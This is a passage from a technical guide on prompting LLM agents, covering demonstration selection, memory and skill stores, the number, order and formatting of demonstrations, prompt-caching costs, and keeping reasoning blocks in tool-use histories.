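| Trained retriever, chosen once | 36.5 | 60.3 | 30.1 |
| DICE, chosen once | 36.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| DICE, chosen at every step | 41.4 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

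More than half of DICE's gain in each environment came from choosing demonstrations again at every step. In an unpaired comparison, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. On HotpotQA, three demonstrations chosen by DICE worked as well as six random ones.

These results are better evidence for selecting demonstrations repeatedly than for the causal theory. The working version assumes that the formula's penalty for task-specific detail is the same for every demonstration, so the penalty doesn't affect which ones are chosen. When demonstrations were selected only once, DICE did no better than the trained retriever on HotpotQA and only about one point better elsewhere.

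### Optimisers that search for a prompt

An optimiser searches for one good prompt in advance, so the agent doesn't need to retrieve demonstrations while it works. DSPy, a framework for building and tuning prompts, includes several optimisers. *PA-CoT* (2026), a study of nutritional advice, describes one called BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch. This optimiser runs the model on training tasks, scores the outputs with a metric and uses the good ones as candidate demonstrations. It then tests different combinations (16 candidate programs in that study) and keeps the best.

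A later DSPy optimiser, MIPROv2, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), it builds a statistical model of the candidate prompts to choose which to try, so it needs far fewer model calls than testing every combination. According to *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), the research behind MIPROv2 found that optimised demonstrations often help much more than instructions alone, and that optimising both works best.

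A search can't make up for a narrow set of examples. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) warns that when DSPy starts from too few examples, the demonstrations it generates can be repetitive, and the model may imitate them too literally.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *GEPA* that rewriting the instructions can work better than searching over demonstrations. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few tasks and gives a language model the trajectories, scores and any error messages. The model diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the candidates. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation task, so a prompt that solves an unusual problem can still be chosen even if its average score is low.

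In tests with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's aggregate gain was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. One of GEPA's HotpotQA prompts instructs the model to search for what the first result left out and not to paraphrase the question. The prompt also includes a short example about the population of Madeira, so instructions and demonstrations aren't fully separate. Both optimisers were still standard baselines in late 2026, for instance in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026).

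An optimiser suits an agent whose tasks are similar enough for one prompt. If the tasks need different procedures, a growing store of demonstrations has the advantage that the agent can use each new success immediately, without running the optimiser again.

### Workflows, skills and lessons

A full trajectory is long and includes detours, so many developers store something shorter. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes several such systems, including Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from successful web-browsing runs. Another shorter format is a skill, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or worked examples, that the agent can open when needed.

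Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, stored the same trajectories in two forms, cleaned-up traces and skills. In 528 matched comparisons, agents completed 61.9% of tasks with skills, 59.1% with no stored material and 55.9% with traces. Agents with traces ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for agents with no stored material. Agents with skills misapplied or ignored them in 10.0% of cases.

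These averages include skills made partly or wholly from failed runs, and whether the runs had succeeded made a large difference. On command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a success rate of 75.5% with skills made from five successes, 59.4% with no skills, and 51.6% with skills made from five failures. Failures were much less harmful when the model writing the skill knew which runs had failed. With skills made from three successes and two failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 74.6% of those tasks when the runs were labeled as successes or failures, and 40.0% when they weren't. However, the agents were tested on the same tasks that had supplied the runs, so this experiment measures how well an agent repeats a task, not how well it handles a new one.

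Even a closely related trajectory may not help with a new task. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a related solved example for each of 99 software bugs, chosen using the benchmark's own labels. The agent fixed 22 to 24 bugs when the examples were summaries or raw trajectories, and 23 with no examples. Raw trajectories also increased token use per task from 452,000 to 768,000.

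Chen and colleagues instead use a document of about 270 tokens that describes how the earlier agent located, understood, fixed and verified the bug. The program adds the earlier agent's edits only if the new agent fails a test, and removes them after one use. Over three runs, the agent fixed 27.6% of the bugs, compared with 24.9% without memory, and used 17% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in fixes, which could be due to chance. The same memory made the strongest agents perform worse.

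The right amount of stored material also depends on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) tested ReAct agents on AppWorld. The agents wrote one to three short lessons after each training task, and duplicates were then merged into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of test tasks without guidelines, 82.7% with a summary of 12 guidelines and 89.3% with all 191. Most of the 191 guidelines each came from a single task, and the summary had left out that kind of specific advice. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with its full set of 199, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its guidelines.

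Models are worse at writing useful skills before they have solved any tasks. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Skills that agents wrote for themselves before starting a task lowered it by 8 to 12 points in the three set-ups tested. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. On financial tasks, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found that curated skills raised the mean score by 0.162, while self-generated ones raised it by only 0.005, a gain that could be zero.

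Even good material helps only if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that Claude completed 55.4% of tasks when told to load every curated skill and 51.2% when it could choose which to load. But loading a skill does not guarantee better accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that skills improved accuracy in only two of 16 comparisons on science and mathematics questions. In one of the others, accuracy fell even though the agent opened the mathematics skill on every attempt. In their memory tests, retained history helped the OpenCode scaffold but hurt OpenClaw and ZeroClaw.

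### What to store and what to delete

A developer should archive the full trajectory of every success, together with the task, the outcome and a log of when the program retrieved it. The prompt can contain a shorter version. With the archive, the developer can later rewrite that version or trace a bad lesson to its source. An early version of Jayaram and colleagues' system lost some of this information when it merged lessons, so it could no longer select guidelines by how many lessons supported them.

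Failures should stay out of the demonstrations. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for adding records to a store. The three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What joins the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
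|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Whatever a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Whatever passes a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that added every new record to the store performed worse than agents that added none. They tended to copy the records they retrieved, so a wrong answer led to similar wrong answers, which then entered the store too.

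Deleting records that the program rarely retrieves is fairly safe. With the strict check, this shrank the health-records store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Deleting records because tasks that used them went badly is riskier. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check judged the outcomes, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

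### Successes that teach bad habits

A successful trajectory can still contain a mistake, as when the ALFWorld agent found its knife without opening any of the closed containers it passed. A store that keeps every success would include this one, and later agents could learn from it to skip closed containers.

A lesson drawn from many tasks can still be wrong. Jayaram and colleagues gave their agent a guideline, derived from many tasks, to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. They fixed this by hand, telling the agent to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

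A low Q score can flag such cases, but someone has to read the trajectory to find the cause. The trajectories that the program retrieves most often should be read first. It also helps to rerun the task in a version where the shortcut would fail, such as the same game with the knife in a drawer. If a task has several successful trajectories, the developer can keep the one in which the agent checked its assumptions, even if it took more steps.

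### When to train on the trajectories

The same store can serve as training data. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the trajectories from their best stores and ran it without demonstrations. The fine-tuned model scored 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft, compared with 93%, 82% and 69% for retrieval with both remedies. Neither method was clearly better, so the choice depends mostly on cost and how often the tasks change.

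Training makes sense when the agent handles many similar tasks, the tools and rules are stable, and there are hundreds or thousands of verified successes. The shorter prompt then saves tokens at every step. Training is also worth trying with a small model that struggles to use demonstrations, as Yao and colleagues' fine-tuned PaLM models suggest. Retrieval is better when tools change or the developer expects to switch models. The store works with any model, and a bad trajectory is easy to delete from it, whereas removing that trajectory's influence from a trained model means training again.

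When a task recurs in almost the same form, the agent may not need to decide each step. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) turns successful trajectories into a graph of steps. An ordinary program executes the graph and calls the language model only at the steps that require it.

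## Setting the number, order and layout of demonstrations

After choosing good demonstrations, a developer still has to decide how many to include, what order to put them in and how to format them. In early experiments, each of these choices could change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Many newer models are less sensitive to these choices, and part of the measured effect comes from scoring programs that reject correct answers. Most of the detailed measurements come from tasks with a single answer, so they are only a rough guide to how agents will behave.

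### How many to include

Early prompts contained few demonstrations partly because no more would fit. GPT-2 could read at most 1,024 tokens, so *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used four demonstrations for most of its datasets, even though each was only a short text with a label. Agent trajectories are much longer. Yao and colleagues used between one and six trajectories as demonstrations, and found that adding more didn't help with question answering.

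As context windows grew, researchers began to test many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) for the finding that, even with hundreds of demonstrations, the largest number may not give the best result. *AdapShot* (2026) found the same with small open-weight models. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% with 256 demonstrations and 73% with 512, and ran out of memory with 1,024. Qwen2.5 7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512.

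Many-shot prompting seems to help least when the model already knows how to do the task. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared eight demonstrations with all the available ones (400 for the two mathematics sets, 250 for the science questions in GPQA). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Demonstrations | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 57.1 |
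| 250 or 400 | 82.3 | 95.1 | 56.7 |

The longer prompts also led to more formatting errors. This would be a serious side effect for an agent.

The length of each demonstration matters as well as the number. In some tests in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when demonstrations retrieved from training problems replaced random ones. The retrieved demonstrations came from hard problems that the model solved only some of the time, so their solutions were much longer. The paper attributes the drop both to this length and to the demonstrations distracting the model from the new problem.

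Models sometimes do best with no demonstrations. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) varied the number of worked examples given to strong models and found that zero gave the highest accuracy in most settings. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), reasoning demonstrations lowered reasoning models' scores on mathematics and science questions, even though the retrieved demonstrations were relevant. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) also found that demonstrations significantly reduced reasoning models' performance, and warns that a few-shot baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

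A model can answer these questions without learning anything about an environment, but agents often have something to learn, such as the commands of an unfamiliar app. In AppWorld, one similar trajectory raised GPT-4o's completion rate by more than 25 points, while a second added less than five. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* suggests why a few demonstrations might be enough. Models formed an internal representation of a small world however many demonstrations they received. More demonstrations shifted that representation to where the model could use it, without making it more accurate.

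### What long demonstrations cost

An agent's scaffold sends the demonstrations to the model again at every step. Suppose a task takes N model calls. The prompt starts with F tokens of instructions and task description and k demonstrations of D tokens each, and every step adds g tokens. The total input is

N · (F + k·D) + g · N(N − 1)/2

With N = 12, F = 2,000, D = 8,000 and g = 500, each demonstration adds 12 × 8,000 = 96,000 tokens per task, close to the about 100,000 that Gupta and colleagues measured in AppWorld.

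Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic lists a price of 1.25 times the normal input rate for storing tokens for five minutes and 0.1 times for reading them back. If the scaffold caches everything and the calls follow each other quickly, the cost in full-price tokens is

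(1.25 + 0.1·(N − 1)) · (F + k·D) + 1.25·g·(N − 1) + 0.1·g·(N − 1)(N − 2)/2

| Demonstrations | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 153,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 249,000 | 52,000 |
| 6 | 633,000 | 127,000 |

Under these assumptions, a task with six demonstrations and caching costs less than a task with one demonstration and no caching. At $10 per million input tokens, each demonstration adds $0.96 per task without caching and $0.19 with it. The gap may be wider for some models. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* reports that the model's cache reads cost 2.5% of the input rate, which would reduce the $0.19 to about $0.12.

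Every row of the table is based on 12 calls, but a good demonstration can reduce that number. GPT-4o took about 22 steps in AppWorld without demonstrations and 13 or 14 with one similar trajectory. The formula without caching gives 160,000 tokens for 22 calls with no demonstration and 169,000 for 13 calls with one, so making fewer calls saves almost as many tokens as the demonstration adds.

Measured savings are of the same order. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, the same length as the instructions plus one demonstration in this example. Caching cut costs by 78% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% to 81% for GPT-5.2 and 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which parts of the prompt they cached.

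The discount depends on an exact match from the first token, so any insertion or reordering ends the match from that point on. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular agent programs. Of these, 108 produced no error and only raised costs or slowed the program. One agent's system prompt began with the current time, to a fraction of a second, so no two prompts started the same way. Another agent rebuilt its system prompt on every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%.

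Demonstrations should therefore come early in the prompt, in a fixed order, before the task and anything else that changes. If all tasks use the same demonstrations and arrive within the cache's lifetime, even the first call of a new task can read them from the cache. Each demonstration in the example then costs the equivalent of 9,600 tokens per task. A demonstration retrieved for one task costs the equivalent of 18,800 because it has to be stored in the cache first. A demonstration that the program replaces at every step gets no discount.

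### How order changes the answer

Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, and six in 720. Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Depending on the order, a model's accuracy in judging the sentiment of new reviews ranged from little better than guessing to more than 85%.

No order of the demonstrations worked well on every model. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% on the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders on two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but not on every task.

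Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of the problem to majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the demonstrations, and recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, a small GPT-3 model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias. Changing only the order of four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

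Majority-label bias also explains why one demonstration can be worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the demonstration's label. The biases also affected open questions. On a test of factual recall, half of the model's answers repeated an answer from the four demonstrations, although repeating one was correct only a quarter of the time.

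Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The program first gives the model the usual demonstrations followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A". If p_cf is the list of probabilities that the model gives each label for this input, and p is the list for a real input, the corrected scores are

q = softmax(W·p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

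The matrix W divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Softmax turns the results into probabilities without changing their order, so the corrected answer is the label with the largest ratio. In one example, the model rated the empty input "N/A" as 61.8% positive. If it rates a real review as 58% positive, the ratios are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative.

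Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that scores still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. They proposed choosing an order in advance, without labelled data. The model writes new unlabelled inputs by continuing the demonstrations. It then classifies these inputs using each candidate order, and the program computes the entropy of the predicted labels. Low entropy means the model gives almost every input the same label, the usual symptom of a bad order, so the program picks the order with the highest entropy. For the largest GPT-2 model, this raised accuracy on film reviews from an average of 66.8% to 81.8%. The best order in each set averaged 86.1%.

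Neither method transfers easily to agents, because both need a short list of possible answers and calibration also needs the model's probabilities. Choosing an order by how evenly the model's predictions are spread across the labels assumes the correct labels are fairly balanced, but an agent may be right to use one command most of the time. The biases are still worth checking for. If a fact-checking agent's mistakes tend to match the verdict in the last demonstration, the developer can change the order or balance the verdicts.

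Recent measurements show smaller order effects. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 points when the order changed and 2.25 when the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations (2.34 against 1.98). On tasks where the model writes out a solution, the choice of demonstrations mattered about 46% more than their order.

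Some of this variation may be specific to the test questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, random changes in individual answers could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points. Still, the results are good reason not to attribute a gain of two or three points to better demonstrations without trying several orders.

Li and colleagues also chose orders using a development set, a group of solved tasks kept separate from the final test. On classification tasks, they tried 16 to 32 orders, and the one that scored best on the development set achieved over 98% of the test accuracy of the best order. The benefit levelled off at about 250 development questions. That percentage exaggerates how powerful the method is. If orders average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 128 would score about 85%, so an average order would already achieve 94%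 of the best order's accuracy. The chosen orders were also no better than random ones on a different mathematics dataset.

### Separators, capitals and spaces

The same demonstration can appear in many layouts. These two contain the same information:

```
Question: ...
Answer: ...

QUESTION: ... || ANSWER: ...
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such differences matter. They wrote a grammar that builds a layout from parts: a label such as "Answer", its capitalization, the separator after it, the space between fields and, for lists, the style of numbering. By changing these parts, a program can generate many layouts with the same meaning. Sclar and colleagues kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, and defined the spread as

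spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2 13B, was 76.

Testing every layout on every question would be expensive, so their tool, FormatSpread, chooses which layouts to test as results come in. It keeps a probability distribution over each layout's true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on a small batch of questions, and updates that layout's distribution. Promising layouts get most of the testing, but uncertain ones are still sometimes tested. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout, and the other half to finding the worst. With GPT-3.5, the tool searched 320 layouts for less than $10 per task on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points. The spread tends to grow as more layouts are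 searched, so this result suggests that GPT-3.5 was less sensitive than the models tested with ten layouts.

Layout can also change which model scores higher, because a layout that suits one model may not suit another. For example, if model A scores 70% with one layout and 62% with a second, while model B scores 66% with both, A leads with the first layout and B with the second. Sclar and colleagues found such reversals between LLaMA-2 13B and 70B. If one model led by at least two points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

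In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 options such as a new line, a comma and "#". The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Best character | Worst character | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
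| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the compared models in first place by choosing the character. But the usual risk is smaller than these extremes suggest. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its worst result, with a question mark, was far from typical. On ARC-Challenge, another set of multiple-choice questions, the four open-weight models' scores varied by only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

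New lines and exclamation marks worked well across models as separators between demonstrations. Stating in the prompt which character separates the demonstrations also raised average scores, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8%. A developer can easily do both by separating demonstrations with new lines and saying so in the instructions.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no format was always best and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that added symbols, such as a doubled colon, affected nine of ten dense models more than capital letters did. Capital letters had the larger effect on five of six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

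### How much of the sensitivity is real

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer style. They scored the responses both with conventional automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and with a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

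On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. It also made the ranking of the four open-weight models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional program already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same results. A good parser can therefore remove much of this variation without a judge.

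On GPQA's harder science questions, however, better scoring raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for all seven models, but that set includes stronger commercial models, which probably rank near the top with any template. Their templates varied wording and answer style, not the character separating demonstrations, so the study doesn't directly explain Su and colleagues' results.

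A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked 50 questions per benchmark, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some of the 12 templates and incorrectly with others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the combination of template and example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. Two layouts with the same success rate may therefore fail on different tasks.

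Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often a change of format made answers unreadable to the scoring program. Across seven tasks and five formats, the average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of readable answers (0.825). When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its answers with the marks that open a code block, and the program could read only 2.8% of them. A limit of 24 tokens per answer probably added to the failures, especially in the format that asked for reasoning first.

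A correct answer in an unreadable format is a scoring error on a knowledge benchmark, but it is a real failure for an agent if the scaffold cannot interpret it. A tolerant parser or function calling fixes this more reliably than searching for the perfect layout.

### What carries over to agents

There is much less evidence on agents. Yao and colleagues' six ReAct prompts for ALFWorld scored between 48% and 71%, but they differed in both the choice and order of demonstrations, so the scores don't isolate the effect of order. Bhambri and colleagues put the matching demonstration last when they included all six task types, but didn't report a version with it first. Gupta and colleagues placed short snippets at the end of the prompt because of recency bias. Their main results compare prompts with and without snippets, so they don't show how much the position helped.

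The effects may be larger in agents because errors can compound over many steps. Suppose a layout lowers the chance of a correct step from 99% to 97%, and any wrong step ruins the task. Over 20 steps, the success rate falls from 0.99²⁰ = 82% to 0.97²⁰ = 54%. But most agents can recover from some errors, and the growing record of their own actions gives them a consistent pattern to follow, which may make the layout of the demonstrations less important. Only testing the agent itself can show which influence is stronger.

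### Choosing settings without overfitting

Trying many settings and keeping the highest score rewards luck. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, with a true success rate of 60%, and each runs on 100 tasks. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 69% by chance. Using the same tasks for every setting reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. A cautious search therefore tests few settings and checks the winner on new tasks:

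1. Fix the parser first and record malformed actions separately from wrong decisions. Otherwise the search may just find the layout that suits a faulty parser.
2. Divide the solved tasks into a pool of demonstrations, a development set and a final test set. Keep variants of the same task in the same group.
3. Start with a plain layout, with new lines between fields and a clear end to each demonstration. Use the same labels as in the live trajectory.
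4. Compare zero, one, two and perhaps four demonstrations, using several sets for each number. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) provides a good model. It drew ten fixed sets for each number, used them for every question, and reported the mean and standard deviation. An agent developer may only be able to afford three. Choose the smallest number whose average is close to the best.
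5. With that number, try three or four orders and one or two other layouts. Run the original setting again as well, to see how much the score changes by chance. If the alternatives differ by no more than that, keep the original.
6. Run the chosen setting once on the test set, and report that score along with the range from development. If the result is disappointing, use new test tasks after any further changes.

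A full search like Li and colleagues', with 16 orders and 250 development tasks, would take 4,000 agent runs. It is worth considering only if the agent is cheap to run and its set of tasks is stable, and the search would have to be repeated if the model changed.

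## Prompting models already trained to reason and use tools

The choice and layout of demonstrations matter most for a model that learns the ReAct pattern from its prompt. Many current models already learned in training to reason between tool calls, so developers can use the prompt mainly for what training didn't cover, such as an unfamiliar tool or a company's rules. With these models, developers also have to decide how much reasoning to pay for, and their programs usually have to return the model's earlier reasoning with each tool result.

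### How the pattern moved into training

Yao and colleagues put thoughts into their demonstrations because an agent would find it very hard to discover useful ones by trial and error. Developers now solve this problem by first fine-tuning the model on trajectories that already contain useful thoughts, then training it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

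MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, describes both stages in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). For fine-tuning, it generated many trajectories with reasoning between the actions and kept the ones that scored well. In reinforcement learning, the reward at step t is

r_t = α · process_t + β · speed_t + performance_t

Performance measures success at the task, and speed compares the time taken with a reference time. The process term penalizes malformed tool calls and rewards well-structured reasoning. The weights α and β determine how much process and speed count. Training therefore teaches the action format and the habit of writing thoughts, both of which a ReAct demonstration used to supply.

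Good trajectories matter in training too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of trajectory. The model averaged about 30% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition when trained on real trajectories, but less than 4% when trained on artificial ones made by replacing parts of a long chain of thought with tool calls. They attribute the difference to features of the real trajectories, such as analysis before a call and recovery after a failed attempt. Yao and colleagues similarly included failed searches in their demonstrations to show how to recover from them.

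### What a current exchange looks like

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks for the revenue from selling 150 units at $50 each and a comparison with the monthly average. In its first response, the model plans the calculation in a thinking block and calls a calculator. The program runs the calculator and returns 7,500. In its second response, the model notes this figure in a new thinking block, turns to the average, and queries a database, which returns 5,200. In a third thinking block, the model works out that the revenue is 44% above average, and then it answers.

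Without interleaved thinking, the model would make the same two calls, but only the first response would contain a thinking block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked this way in early 2025. According to an Anthropic developer notebook, it produced no further thinking after a tool result until the user sent another message.

The table compares the 2022 method with current Claude models.

| | ReAct prompt | Current Claude models |
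|---|---|---|
| Source of the pattern | Demonstrations | Training |
| Thought | Text after the label "Thought" | A thinking block, separate from the reply |
| Action | Text that a parser reads | A structured tool call |
| What stops the model before the result | A stop sequence | The tool call itself |
| When the model thinks | At every step, or where the demonstrations suggest | When the model judges it useful, guided by an effort setting |
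| What the developer can read | The whole thought | At most a summary |

The thinking can be sparse. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that a model typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a user's message and may do none in later requests, even at the highest effort. Yao and colleagues' household agent similarly wrote thoughts only at some points in the game.

The thoughts are much less accessible than in ReAct. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. A different model writes the readable summary, which many newer Claude models omit by default. Some also write short progress updates for the person watching between tool calls, but these are separate from the reasoning. A person therefore can't correct such an agent by deleting a false sentence from its thoughts, as Yao and colleagues did in the keychain game,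 and would have to address the mistake in a new message.

### Keeping earlier reasoning in the history

A ReAct program keeps every thought because it only ever adds to one running text. A program that uses a chat API sends a list of separate messages with each request, and it can easily leave the thinking out. If H_t is the history at step t, r_t the reasoning, a_t the tool call and o_t the result, the next history is one of these:

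with reasoning: H_{t+1} = (H_t, r_t, a_t, o_t)

without reasoning: H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_t)

Soon after releasing M2, MiniMax (2025) noticed that many users' programs were dropping the reasoning, and published scores for both versions.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
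| GAIA (research with tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (search) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The first two differences would be too large to attribute to chance even if each benchmark had only 200 tasks. The last difference is 11 of 500 problems, which could easily be chance. The GAIA difference is also uncertain if MiniMax used the 103-question version that appears in its later report, since 7.8 points would then be about eight answers.

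The 2026 report describes an ablation of the same kind but gives no scores. Read literally, its sentence means that removing the reasoning produced the gains, but the surrounding text supports the opposite reading, and Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also takes it to mean that removal lowered performance. The report describes the effect as particularly large in deep search and software engineering. The 2025 scores support this for search, but software shows the smallest difference of the five. The report may refer to a different test or a later version of the model.

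Dropping the reasoning hurts because the remaining history records what the agent did but not why. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* says of M2 that "its context is its memory". Suppose a customer-service agent has worked out that a ticket can't be refunded but can be exchanged. If the program deletes that conclusion, the agent has to derive it again from the policy at the next step, and it may get a different answer. Rejected hypotheses disappear too, so a search agent may return to a lead it has already ruled out.

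Another possible cause is that M2 was trained on trajectories that included the earlier reasoning, so a history without it differs from the training data. MiniMax's scores can't be used to separate this cause from the first. A model trained on histories without that reasoning might lose less.

Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks complete and unmodified while the model is still working on a user's request, and recommends returning them afterwards too. Older Claude models ignore blocks from before the user's latest message, but most newer ones keep them all. MiniMax's head of engineering, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said that OpenAI's newer Responses API could pass reasoning back but its Chat Completions API couldn't. MiniMax blames the popularity of Chat Completions for many of the faulty M2 set-ups.

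The rules became stricter in 2026. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that returns an error if a program has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before a thinking block. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to new accounts on several other models. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Developers can avoid the error by letting the API discard the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens.

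The check conflicts with some ways of retrieving demonstrations. DICE replaces the demonstrations at the top of the prompt at every step, which changes the text before every earlier thinking block. Removing a snippet that the program inserted for one step also changes the text before the thinking block that followed the snippet. With these models, the program should choose its demonstrations before the first call, or add new ones at the end and leave them there.

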